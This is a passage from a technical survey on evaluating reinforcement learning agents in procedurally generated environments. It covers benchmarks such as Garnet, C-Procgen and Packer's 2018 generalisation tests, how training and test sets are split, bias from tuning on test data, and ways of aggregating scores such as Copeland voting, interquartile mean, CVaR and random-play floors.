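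This generator needs its own validity check, because a cell without a tile would give the agent nothing to base a decision on. It starts with a regular arrangement of tiles that covers the grid, then moves them one at a time to random places, keeping every cell covered.

| Parameter | What it controls | Part of | Possible values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s | Size of the grid | Task | Whole numbers from 2 |
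| p | Chance that a move goes the wrong way | Task | 0 to just under 0.5 |
| σ | Size of the observation error | Link between agent and task | 0 or more |
| χ | Tiles per decision cell (expressiveness) | Agent | Above 0, up to 1 |
| w | Width of each tile (generalisation) | Agent | Odd numbers from 1 to 2s − 3 |

Since χ and w belong to the agent, this generator sets more than the environment, which is all that the pair (Θ, μ) covers. The advantage is that competing methods have to use the same tiles, so any difference between their scores comes from how they learn. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone set the five parameters by hand and averaged only over random seeds. Their results therefore show where each method does well instead of giving a single average over μ.

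### Sarsa against CMA-ES

The main comparison was between Sarsa and CMA-ES, which learn in very different ways. Sarsa estimates how much future reward each action will bring and corrects its estimates after every step. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, evaluates whole policies rather than individual steps. It draws a batch of possible weights from a bell-shaped distribution, runs each resulting policy for multiple episodes, and shifts the distribution towards the weights that performed best.

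Both methods have their own settings, such as Sarsa's learning rate. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone searched for the best settings for each problem, which took tens of thousands of training runs. They then trained each tuned method at least 1,000 times with different seeds and tested every resulting policy on 1,000 episodes. Hardly any user could do this much tuning, so the scores are closer to each method's best performance than to its usual performance.

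With a full table and no observation error, Sarsa outperformed CMA-ES at all nine combinations of three grid sizes and three levels of randomness. Sarsa was close to optimal within a few thousand episodes, and CMA-ES had not caught up after 50,000. Larger grids hurt CMA-ES more because the number of weights it has to search grows with the square of s. CMA-ES also needed more episodes to evaluate each policy as the moves became less predictable. On the 10×10 grid, the best number of episodes per policy rose from 38 at p = 0 to 77 at p = 0.2 and 152 at p = 0.4.

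Reducing the number of tiles reversed the ranking. On a 10×10 grid with p = 0.2, tiles five cells wide and no observation error, Sarsa scored higher than CMA-ES when χ was 0.7 or higher, and CMA-ES scored higher when χ was 0.5 or lower. Sarsa's score fell from nearly 0.9 at χ = 1 to about 0.7 at χ = 0.4. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone suggest that a few coarse tiles often cannot represent the accurate estimates of future reward that Sarsa needs, but can still represent a good policy. CMA-ES only has to rank the better action first.

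Observation errors lowered both methods' scores, and which one scored higher then depended on the tile width. Sarsa did best when it relied more on the rewards it received and less on its estimates for the next state. This makes sense because an estimate based on a faulty position reading may belong to the wrong cell.

The length of training also mattered. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone compared the methods on three problems, all with s = 10 and p = 0.2, for between 5,000 and 1,000,000 episodes:

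| Problem | Up to 25,000 episodes | 50,000 episodes | 1,000,000 episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full table, no observation error | Sarsa | Sarsa | Sarsa, by less |
| Half as many tiles as cells, no observation error | Sarsa | CMA-ES | CMA-ES |
| Full table, σ = 4 | Sarsa | Sarsa | Sarsa, by less |

Sarsa usually stopped improving after a few thousand episodes, while CMA-ES was still improving after a million. A study that stopped at 25,000 episodes would have missed CMA-ES's advantage on the second problem. The best tile width for CMA-ES also changed with training time. With σ = 2 and χ = 1, it was three cells after 50,000 episodes but one cell after 500,000. Wide tiles help CMA-ES find roughly the right policy quickly, but later prevent it from refining the choice in each cell.

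Sarsa's score was highest at tile width w = 1, fell until w = 5, rose again until w = 9 and then dropped. The pattern remained after ten times as much training, and larger grids also produced several dips. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone had no firm explanation, though they suspected an effect of the grid's edges. A test of only two widths could therefore suggest that wider tiles hurt Sarsa or that they help it, depending on which two were chosen.

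The results also led Kalyanakrishnan and Stone to combine the methods by running Sarsa for 2,500 episodes and then starting CMA-ES from the learned weights. The combination did at least as well as CMA-ES alone at every setting they tried, and better when observation errors were small and there were many tiles.

It's unclear how far any of this carries over to practical tasks. The agent has only two actions, and random starting positions remove most of its need to explore. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone designed the problems by trial and error, looking for ones that would reveal trends, and presented their findings as starting points for further study. The exact threshold in χ probably means little outside this grid. The more useful finding is that neither method is better overall, which testing at a single fixed setting could not have shown.

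### Random decision processes

Garnet, a generator widely used in theoretical work, produces random MDPs without the grid's neighbouring cells or direction of travel. *Functional Acceleration for Policy Mirror Descent* (2024) expands the name as "Generalized Average Reward Non-stationary Environment Test-bench". The generator goes back to Archibald, McKinnon and Thomas, who complained in *On the generation of Markov decision processes* (1995) that existing generators gave researchers little control over the properties of test problems and often produced untypical ones.

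The basic version has three parameters: the number of states, the number of actions, and a branching factor b, which is the number of states that can follow each action. *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2022) gives the recipe:

1. For each combination of state and action, pick b different next states at random.
2. Draw b − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1 and use them to cut the interval from 0 to 1 into b pieces.
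3. Use the lengths of the pieces as the probabilities of the b next states.
4. Give each state a random reward between −1 and 1.

With b = 3 and cuts at 0.2 and 0.7, for example, the three next states have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With b = 1 there are no cuts, so the outcome of every action is certain.

Researchers adapt the recipe to their question. To make rewards scarce, *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2016) gives 90% of the states no reward. *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) adds a 0.001 probability of staying in the same state, which prevents the process from getting locked into a fixed cycle. This is a validity check like those for mazes, but it ensures that a mathematical assumption holds rather than that a path to the goal exists.

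Garnets are also convenient for parameter sweeps. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) compares planning methods on problems with 50, 100 or 200 states, 2, 5 or 10 actions, and branching factors of 1, 2 or 10, and breaks down the results by each parameter. Because the instances are small, researchers can solve many of them. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses 50 samples for each problem in one comparison. Garnets are still used. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) uses a modified Garnet with 10 states and 5 actions to test a method for learning under safety constraints.

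The Garnet generator suits learning and planning methods, which start afresh on every problem. It is unsuitable for testing a finished policy on new instances unless the policy also receives a description of each one. The best action in state 3 of one Garnet is unrelated to the best action in state 3 of the next, so without that description no fixed policy can be optimal in all of them.

Garnets may not be representative of practical problems, although both the 2016 and the 2024 policy-mirror-descent papers describe them as abstract but representative. The generator chooses next states without regard to distance, so no state has neighbours in any useful sense, and the agent can often reach most of the environment within a few steps. In a maze or a robot-arm task, by contrast, similar positions usually call for similar actions. In the grid of Kalyanakrishnan and Stone, value changes gradually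 from one cell to the next, which wide tiles can exploit. A basic Garnet has no such structure, so it cannot test whether a method would use it well.

### Seed-only generators and exposed parameters

Garnet and the grid let the researcher set every parameter, but many game generators accept only a seed, which determines all the features of a level. Kirk and colleagues call these generators "black-box" and object to relying on them alone. A researcher can choose how many seeds to train on, but cannot ask for levels with wider gaps or an unfamiliar mix of obstacles. To find out which feature makes an agent fail, the researcher must label the generated levels or analyse the generator's code. It is also hard to verify that a test level contains a combination of features the agent never met in training.

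Kirk and colleagues object to using seeds alone, but they think randomness is often the only practical way to get enough variety, particularly in layouts. They recommend that the researcher control the important features and the generator fill in the rest. Their examples are Obstacle Tower, which generates floor layouts but lets researchers control the visual features, and MiniHack, which lets researchers specify a whole level or leave parts of it to chance.

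A researcher can adjust a parameter without showing its value to the agent. *CARL* (2021), a collection of tasks with adjustable parameters, distinguishes between explicit context, which the environment supplies directly, and implicit context, which the agent must infer from its observations. In Leaper, for example, a researcher may set the number of road lanes while the agent sees only the screen and has to recognise the lanes from it.

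### Opening up Procgen

The original Procgen lets researchers vary levels only by seed, apart from its difficulty modes and a few special variants. Tan, Wang and Wang rewrote its source code to create C-Procgen, which lets researchers read and set the parameters behind each level, such as map size, agent speed and rewards. Researchers can also change these parameters between episodes, or run several copies of a game at once with different values. The 2023 paper lists more than 200 parameters across the 16 games, while the follow-up, *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit* (2024), gives the number as over 100. The follow-up also reports that C-Procgen is only slightly slower than the original, running at about 710 frames per second compared with 750.

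Access to the parameters revealed restrictions that were not visible from the seeds. In Leaper's easy mode, the number of road lanes always equals the number of river lanes, from zero to three of each. Only four of the 16 possible combinations occur, so an agent never faces, for example, three road lanes without three river lanes. In Ninja, a game about jumping between ledges, the chance of a bomb rises from 0 to 0.25 and then 0.5 as the range of gap widths increases. An agent that fails on the harder levels may be bad at long jumps or at avoiding bombs, and its score on the original levels cannot show which.

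Tan and colleagues then tested whether Leaper's missing combinations affect learning. They trained agents for 25 million steps on the original four combinations, on those four plus six others, and on all 16, with five runs for each set. They measured how much each combination contributed to the training loss, which indicates where training is still correcting the agent. With the original four, the loss had not concentrated on the hardest combination by the end of training. With the six additions, it began to shift there after about 2 million steps. Using all 16 also sped up learning, but by less than adding six did.

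The additional levels seem to have prepared the agent for the hard ones, though this experiment covers only one game. Removing levels had mixed effects in other games. Leaving out one group stopped progress in CoinRun, while some omissions in Climber and Heist improved the overall score. The choice of Θ can therefore change how well an agent learns the hard levels even if those levels stay the same.

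C-Procgen gives researchers control over how levels are generated but makes results harder to compare. Tan and colleagues warned in 2023 that so many parameters could overwhelm users and that studies with different settings would not be comparable. They did not propose a standard set of training and test levels, and the 2024 follow-up did not include one either. Two researchers can therefore both report results on C-Procgen's Leaper even after testing their agents on different ranges of levels.

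## How are training and test environments separated?

A generator becomes a benchmark when someone adds rules for which instances the agent trains on, how much training it gets, and which instances count towards its score. Kirk and colleagues call these rules the evaluation protocol. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that a protocol should specify what the agent may do during the test, such as explore, update its memory or adjust its parameters. One generator can support many protocols, and an agent that does well under one may fail under another.

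### Splitting by seed

Kirk and colleagues describe three options for generators that accept only a seed:

- **One training instance.** The agent trains on a single level and faces the full distribution in the test. Kirk and colleagues found no seed-only benchmark that does this, probably because it is too hard.
- **A small set.** The agent trains on a fixed sample of levels, and the test again covers the full distribution. Procgen works this way. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) gives the standard numbers as 200 levels and 25 million steps in easy mode, and 500 levels and 200 million steps in hard mode.
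- **Everything except a held-out sample.** The agent trains on the full distribution, apart from some seeds that the researcher reserves for the test. Researchers often use this option with MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds.

A training set is small if an agent can memorise it and still do badly on other levels, so how many levels count as small depends on the generator. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 training levels were enough for similar training and test scores in MiniGrid, while more than 10,000 were needed in Procgen.

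Procgen's full distribution includes the training levels, so an agent could occasionally be tested on a level it has already seen. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) rules this out by training on levels 0 to 199 and testing only on levels 200 and above.

A good score after training on a small set of levels is evidence that the method can learn general behaviour from a limited sample, but after training on nearly all the levels, it shows only that the policy has not just memorised them. Kirk and colleagues consider the latter a weak test of generalisation, but still think it should be the default throughout reinforcement learning, where researchers have usually tested agents on the environment they trained on.

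### Friction and gravity

When a generator exposes its parameters, the researcher can also choose what will be new about the test instances. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent that trains under varying friction and gravity. In each training instance, one of the two is fixed at 1 and the other is between 0.5 and 1, so the agent never trains with both below 1.

| Type of test | Examples (friction, gravity) | What a high score supports |
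| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpolation | (0.5, 1), (1, 1) | The policy works across the conditions it trained on |
| Combinatorial interpolation | (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.9) | The policy can handle familiar values in unfamiliar combinations |
| Extrapolation | (0.2, 0.5), (1.1, 1.5) | The policy works at the tested values outside its training range |

The type of test depends on both the training set and the test instance. If friction and gravity had varied independently between 0.5 and 1 in training, testing at (0.5, 0.9) would be ordinary interpolation.

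Kirk and colleagues also define combinatorial interpolation geometrically, but this definition doesn't quite match their example. It covers the convex hull of the training set, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the training points. Here the hull is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5). The point (0.8, 0.8) lies inside it, but (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) do not. The looser definition, which covers new combinations of familiar values, fits all their examples but includes points further from anything the agent has seen.

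Benjamins and colleagues applied this protocol to CartPole, varying the pole's length and the time between the agent's decisions. They compared a full rectangle of training values with two narrower sets, in which one parameter stayed at or near a fixed value while the other varied. Agents trained on the rectangle did fairly well inside it and for some distance beyond. Agents were unreliable at both combinatorial interpolation and extrapolation, whether or not they saw the parameters.

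### Which splits are harder?

Kirk and colleagues expect difficulty to depend partly on whether a parameter's values have a natural order, as friction does and a choice of colour scheme does not. From easiest to hardest, they rank the tests as follows:

1. Interpolation along an ordered parameter.
2. New combinations that involve an unordered parameter, such as a familiar colour scheme in an unfamiliar layout.
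3. Extrapolation along an ordered parameter.
4. Extrapolation along an unordered parameter, such as a colour scheme the agent has never seen.

A test also becomes harder with each additional parameter outside the training range, and easier with more training instances or a wider training range. More training steps on the same instances help only up to a point, because they add little variety. These rules only partially order tests by difficulty. They don't determine, for example, whether friction slightly above the training range is harder than an unusual combination of familiar values. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to cope with entirely unseen values. They think agents will also need, for example, built-in assumptions about how the environment varies or the ability to adapt during the test.

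The split also has to match the claim it is meant to support. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot tested in new episodes with the same kitchen, objects and camera. The results are no evidence of how the robot would perform in other kitchens. For similar reasons, Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores on several test sets. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) does this with 20 parameter settings for training, 20 for testing inside the training range and 20 for testing outside it. *RELIC* (2026) tests on larger problems than those used in training, for example by training planners on problems with 40 nodes and testing them on problems with 50 and 80.

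### The 2018 comparison

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a common test because earlier studies had all used different tasks and splits. They built three versions of each of six standard tasks. The deterministic version keeps every parameter at its default. The random version draws each parameter uniformly from a range around the default, and the extreme version draws each one from just above or below that range. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the defaults would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

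| Task | Condition for success | Random range (default in brackets) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | Balance the pole for 195 steps | Push force 5–15 (10); pole length 0.25–0.75 (0.5); pole mass 0.05–0.5 (0.1) |
| Mountain Car | Reach the top within 110 steps | Push force 0.0005–0.005 (0.001); car mass 0.001–0.005 (0.0025) |
| Acrobot | Swing the tip up to the target height within 80 steps | Length, mass and moment of inertia of the links, each 0.75–1.25 (1) |
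| Pendulum | Stay within 60 degrees of upright for the last 100 of 200 steps | Length and mass, each 0.75–1.25 (1) |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot | Walk 20 metres | Power 0.7–1.1 (0.9); torso density 750–1,250 (1,000); joint friction 0.5–1.1 (0.8) |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Travel 20 metres | Power 0.6–0.9 (0.75); density and friction as for HalfCheetah |

In the extreme version, the pendulum's length and mass are each 0.5–0.75 or 1.25–1.5. HalfCheetah's power is 0.5–0.7 or 1.1–1.3, its density 500–750 or 1,250–1,500, and its friction 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4. Hopper has the same density and friction ranges, but its power is 0.4–0.6 or 0.9–1.1.

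Packer and colleagues measured the percentage of successful episodes instead of the return, because a heavier torso changes how much energy a robot uses and therefore its reward. The criterion for success, travelling twenty metres, is the same for every robot.

Pairing each training version with each test version gives nine combinations, five of which are used to calculate three summary scores. "Default" is the success rate when both training and testing use the deterministic version. "Interpolation" is the success rate when both use the random version. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of three success rates: deterministic to random, deterministic to extreme, and random to extreme. It therefore combines results from agents trained on a single instance with results from agents trained on a range, and it is zero if any of the three rates is zero.

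The study compared two ordinary algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods designed for generalisation. EPOpt concentrates on the hardest environments; here it trained on all episodes at first, then only on the worst-scoring 10% of each batch. RL² uses a recurrent network that receives its own past actions and rewards over two episodes in the same instance, so that it can learn to adapt. Packer and colleagues built both methods on top of A2C and PPO. They trained each agent for 15,000 episodes, tested it on 1,000, and repeated the experiment five times. The table shows average success rates over the six tasks, in per cent.

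| Algorithm | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2C | Feed-forward | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| A2C | Recurrent | 81 | 72 | 61 |
| PPO | Feed-forward | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| PPO | Recurrent | 27 | 41 | 22 |
| EPOpt-A2C | Feed-forward | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt-A2C | Recurrent | 10 | 21 | 5 |
| EPOpt-PPO | Feed-forward | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| EPOpt-PPO | Recurrent | 6 | 15 | 10 |
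| RL²-A2C | Recurrent | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL²-PPO | Recurrent | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones, and that training on varied environments was often enough for good interpolation. Extrapolation was usually harder. PPO with a feed-forward network succeeded in 86% of Hopper episodes with default values, 40% in the interpolation test and 10% in the extrapolation test.

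Mountain Car was an exception. The same PPO agent scored 84% on interpolation and 90% on extrapolation, apparently because many of the extreme settings gave the car a strong push that made the hill easy to climb. Values outside the training range are therefore not always harder. *CellARC* (2025), a set of generated puzzles, avoids this problem by using the most difficult puzzles for its extrapolation test, but a low score there may reflect difficulty as much as unfamiliarity.

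### Do ordinary algorithms really generalise better?

The scores support a narrower conclusion than the headline conclusion. EPOpt-PPO with a feed-forward network had the best interpolation score, and it beat plain PPO on both interpolation and extrapolation in Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the three tasks where actions are continuous quantities such as forces rather than choices from a short list. Many of the specialised methods' low scores elsewhere come from agents that never learned even the default task, so those scores are weak evidence of how well the methods generalise once they work.

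Tuning was also uneven. Going by the published lists, A2C had 36 combinations of settings for each network, PPO had nine and EPOpt-PPO had three. This makes the comparison between A2C and EPOpt-PPO less convincing, but it can't explain the weak results of RL²-A2C, which also had 36.

Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, returned to the Hopper and HalfCheetah tests with a carefully tuned recurrent agent that used a standard learning algorithm and had no access to the physical parameters. On Hopper, the agent matched EPOpt-PPO at interpolation and beat it at extrapolation, scoring about 29% against 21%. This supports the idea that an ordinary method can compete with a specialised one. It also suggests that the recurrent agents of 2018, including a recurrent PPO that scored zero on all three Hopper measures, did badly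 because of how they were built. However, Ni and colleagues reused the 2018 scores for EPOpt-PPO without retuning it, and they chose their own best design using its results on the benchmark.

The broader claim that specialised methods don't help has not held up against other evidence. Kirk and colleagues list five methods that alter or mix the agent's training images, all of which improved test scores on Procgen or its game CoinRun. A new method does still need a well-tuned ordinary algorithm as its baseline.

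### Tuning and validation environments

Using test instances to choose a policy can inflate its reported score, even if the agent never trained on them. Suppose a researcher saves 20 versions of a policy during training, each with a true success rate of 60%. If the researcher tests each version on 100 independent episodes, the scores will have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and the highest will be about 69% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the policy's success rate by about nine points. Choosing learning rates or network sizes by their test scores causes the same bias.

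The solution is to compare all 20 versions on a third group of instances, the validation set, and then run only the best one on the test set. Its expected test score is 60, because good luck on the validation episodes does not carry over to new ones. A generator can easily supply the extra instances. The standard Procgen protocol has no validation levels, but a researcher could train on levels 0 to 199, tune on levels 200 to 299 and test on the rest.

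Validation instances for a claim about extrapolation should come from outside the range reserved for the test. A designer who picks settings that work at a friction of 0.2 has fitted the method to that value, even if the agent never trained on it. Packer and colleagues followed this rule by tuning each agent on the version it trained on. Their default and interpolation scores are less independent of tuning, because the team tuned and tested on the same version without a separate validation stage.

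Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that settings can perform much worse on new random seeds than on the seeds used to tune them. Their seeds control randomness in both the training run, such as the agent's initial network, and the environment. On Acrobot, where an agent loses a point for every step it takes, an automatic tuner found PPO settings that lost 71 points on the tuning seed but an average of 341 on ten new seeds. Using five tuning seeds did not help, with losses of 79 in tuning and 465 in the test. On the Procgen game Bigfish, another tuner's settings performed about five times worse on the test seeds.

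Eimer and colleagues recommend fixing the training and test sets, including the environment variations and seeds, before tuning begins. They also recommend tuning only on the training set, reporting results on new seeds, and giving competing methods the same tuning budget. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) follows part of this advice by tuning on four seeds and reporting results on ten new ones. But in one benchmark with five related tasks per group, it tunes on two tasks and reports scores on all five, so only the scores on the other three show how well the tuned settings transfer to new tasks.

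Validation environments also need enough variety to represent the test environments. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments, each of which tuned hyperparameters on two randomly chosen environments out of six and then compared algorithms on all six. The conclusions varied widely between experiments, even with 100 seeds for tuning, but were noticeably more stable when tuning used three environments.

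## How is performance across many environments scored?

A test on a generator produces a score for every environment, and the evaluator has to combine them into a ranking. The usual way is to average them, but an average makes sense only if a point is worth the same in every environment. Whiteson and colleagues illustrated the problem with two pairs of temperatures that mix Celsius and Fahrenheit:

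| | First reading | Second reading | Average as written | Average in Celsius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair 1 | −32 °C | 130 °F | 49 | 11.2 |
| Pair 2 | −10 °C | 100 °F | 45 | 13.9 |

Pair 1 has the higher average until someone converts everything to Celsius.

Rewards have the same problem because their scale is often arbitrary. Mountain Car takes away one point per step, but it could take away 1,000 or 0.001 without changing which policy is best. In an average over several tasks, the 1,000-point version would almost entirely determine the ranking, and the 0.001-point version would barely affect it. Environments from a single generator can also differ in difficulty and episode length, and those with the widest spread of scores have the most influence on the average.

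Rescaling the scores helps, but a poor reference point can still distort the average. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that recent papers on Procgen had divided each game's score by PPO's score. In the few games where PPO scored close to zero, even a small gain became a huge ratio, so those games dominated the averages. Agarwal and colleagues recommended rescaling with Cobbe and colleagues' reference scores instead.

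### Counting wins

Another approach, suggested by Whiteson and colleagues, is to estimate how likely one agent is to outscore the other in a randomly drawn environment. Both agents run on the same environments, and the evaluator counts each one's wins. The sign test then gives the probability of a count at least that lopsided if the agents were equally likely to win in each environment. For example, with 100 environments and no ties, a given agent would then win 60 or more about 3% of the time.

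The score no longer depends on the units, but it also doesn't reflect how large each win is. In the three-pole example, policy A beats B on two of the three poles, although B has the higher mean.

To choose among more than two agents, Whiteson and colleagues used Copeland's method, a voting rule. The agents' ranking by score in each environment counts as one vote, and the winner is the agent with the best record in head-to-head contests. They applied the method to their tile-coding experiment, which had thousands of configurations to choose from. In Mountain Car and Acrobot, it picked the same configuration of the adaptive agent as the average score did. In Puddle World it picked a different one, but the two performed about equally well.

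They then combined all three tasks into one generator, and the configuration with the highest average score did significantly worse in head-to-head comparisons than the one Copeland's method had picked. This shows that the choice of summary can change the winner. It doesn't prove that the average picked the wrong configuration, because Copeland's method is itself based on head-to-head wins. Whiteson and colleagues preferred counting wins when the environments are very different, and averaging when they are similar and represent a real uncertainty, such as the wind a helicopter will fly in.

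*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) develops the voting idea further and compares several rules. One difficulty is that head-to-head results can go in a circle. If three environments rank the agents ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Under Copeland's method, the three agents tie. Lanctot and colleagues favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which gives each agent a probability instead of always naming one winner.

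Adding near-copies of an agent can also change the ranking that Copeland's method produces. This is a weakness for tuning, because a set of 3,024 configurations is likely to include many near-copies.

Luck also affects comparisons on individual environments. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, using 40 episodes per method on each level. It calculated that, with this many episodes, the measured success rates of two identical policies would differ by an average of about 9 percentage points on a level that both solve half the time.

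### Mean, typical case and worst case

Even when scores are comparable, the evaluator has to decide which environments matter most. Suppose policy C has success rates of 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 in eight environments, while policy D succeeds half the time in each.

| Summary | Calculation | C | D | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | Average all the scores | 0.575 | 0.5 | How well does the policy do on average? |
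| Interquartile mean | Drop the lowest and highest quarters, then average the rest | 0.65 | 0.5 | How well does it do in a typical environment? |
| Worst case | Take the lowest score | 0 | 0.5 | How badly did it do in the hardest environment tested? |
| Conditional value at risk (25%) | Average the lowest quarter | 0.05 | 0.5 | How well does it do in the environments it handles worst? |

Agarwal and colleagues recommend comparing training methods by the interquartile mean of scores pooled across all training runs and tasks. A few extreme scores affect it less than they affect the mean, and it needs fewer runs than the median to give a precise result. It also falls sharply if an agent scores zero on nearly half the tasks, while the median may not change.

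In a robustness test, though, ignoring the lowest quarter of scores may hide the failures the evaluator is looking for. A policy that fails completely in 20% of environments and succeeds in all the rest has a perfect interquartile mean. *SUN* (2026), a study of exploration methods, has a less extreme case. On one measure, a version of its method ranked second by the interquartile mean but fifth by the median, because some of its training runs collapsed on the two hardest mazes.

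Scoring by the worst case has the opposite problem, because a single environment decides the score. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) scores each game-playing program by its lowest result over a set of generated levels. This stops a program from winning through one lucky level. It also saves time because the search can drop a program as soon as one result falls below the best minimum so far. But the minimum depends on how many levels the evaluator tries. A policy that fails on 1% of levels has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 10 levels and a 63% chance in 100, so scores from tests of different sizes are not comparable. A single impossible level would also give every policy the lowest score.

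### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean score over the worst fraction α of environments. At α = 100% it equals the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, proposed it as a test of robustness for agents trained on generated levels. They criticised the usual hand-designed test levels as arbitrary, and they wanted to check the claim that certain training methods prepare agents for the worst solvable levels. Their procedure has four steps:

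1. Generate 10,000 random levels that can be solved.
2. Run the policy for 10 episodes on each.
3. Select the α per cent of levels where it did worst.
4. Run it again on those levels and report the success rate in the new episodes.

On JaxNav, a simulated robot-navigation task, all the training methods had similar mean success rates. But on the worst levels, Rutherford and colleagues' method, which trains on levels that the agent solves only some of the time, did better than the existing ones over a wide range of α.

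Step 4 needs new episodes because a policy can do badly on a level by chance. Gilewicz and colleagues give an example in which a policy has a 50% chance of solving each of 2,000 levels and plays four episodes on each. By chance, it will fail all four episodes on about 6% of the levels and succeed only once on another 25%. The worst quarter of the results will therefore have a success rate of about 0.19, even though all the levels are equally hard. To avoid this, they rank the levels using one set of episodes, score them using another, then swap the two sets and repeat. This method can instead make the score too high, because a noisy ranking puts some easier levels in the "worst" group.

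CVaR and the mean can favour different methods. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) tested versions of a training method on MiniGrid mazes. The version that picked levels the agent sometimes solves had the better average on held-out mazes, but the one that picked levels by regret (how far the agent fell short of the best achievable return) did far better on the worst mazes.

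Training only for the worst case can also reduce performance under ordinary conditions. In one task in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (2019), a one-legged robot has to jump over a box. Under some policies, the robot cleared the box easily at the usual ground friction of 2.0 but slipped and fell in the rare case of 0.1. Policies trained to account for CVaR avoided these falls and did significantly better under ordinary conditions than policies trained only for the worst case.

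### The generalisation gap on its own

The generalisation gap can be misleading for trained agents as well as random ones. An agent that scores 40 in training and 38 on the test has a gap of 2, while one that scores 90 and 80 has a gap of 10 but is better in both settings. Kirk and colleagues add that the gap may be small just because the test environments are easier, and that its size may mean little if rewards differ between training and test. They recommend using the gap alongside the test score, for instance to break ties or when a user most needs assurance that performance will not drop after training.

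Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, provides a real example from the Procgen game Starpilot. After 8 million training steps, agents scored 18.35 on new levels with a gap of −0.23, and after 25 million steps they scored 27.87 with a gap of 2.11. Judged by the gap, the longer-trained agents were worse at generalising, yet they scored about 50% more on the new levels. (The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so training length may not explain the whole change.)

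### Eight Procgen games against a random floor

Keshari mainly argues that a gap needs a reference point, and he proposes the random floor, which is the score of an agent that picks its actions at random. He trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games, with six training runs per game, and tested them on 100 other levels. He then measured the random agent's score on the same levels, using the same test code.

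He also compared two ways of using a trained policy, which assigns a probability to each of 15 possible actions. The evaluator can sample an action according to these probabilities or always take the most likely one. The table gives the average scores on the test levels after 8 million training steps.

| Game | Random floor | Actions sampled | Likeliest action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
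| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same trained networks scored five times the floor when they sampled their actions and about half the floor when they always took the most likely action. This happened in all six runs. In Fruitbot, taking the most likely action was better in all six, so no general correction can convert scores from one action-selection rule to the other.

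To explain the Miner result, Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most likely action can get stuck repeating a mistake, while a random one eventually finds the solution. The trained agent in Ghosh and colleagues' guessing game similarly kept repeating the same wrong answer. Keshari also checked whether split probabilities could be the cause. Several of the 15 actions often have the same effect, so the agent may not choose the move it favours overall because that move's probability is divided between them. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing did not bring Miner above the floor, which makes this explanation less likely.

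In Heist, where each level is worth either 10 points or nothing, agents that sampled their actions solved about 29% of the test levels, while random play solved 32%. After 25 million steps, their training score had risen to 6.94, well above the random-play floor of 3.54, but their test score was still only 3.00. The gap of 3.94 between these scores does not by itself reveal that the agents did no better than chance on new levels. When agents took their most likely action instead of sampling, the gap after 8 million steps was only 0.71, because they scored below the floor on both sets of levels.

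Keshari then examined the public code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested agents on separate levels, and all eleven sampled actions when testing the type of agent he studied. Nine did so without explicitly choosing to in the code that runs the test, so the researchers may have inherited the rule without thinking about it. Six reported a running average from training, which mixes results from several versions of the policy. Keshari doesn't claim that any published result is wrong, and he didn't measure how much the running averages differ from tests of a finished policy.

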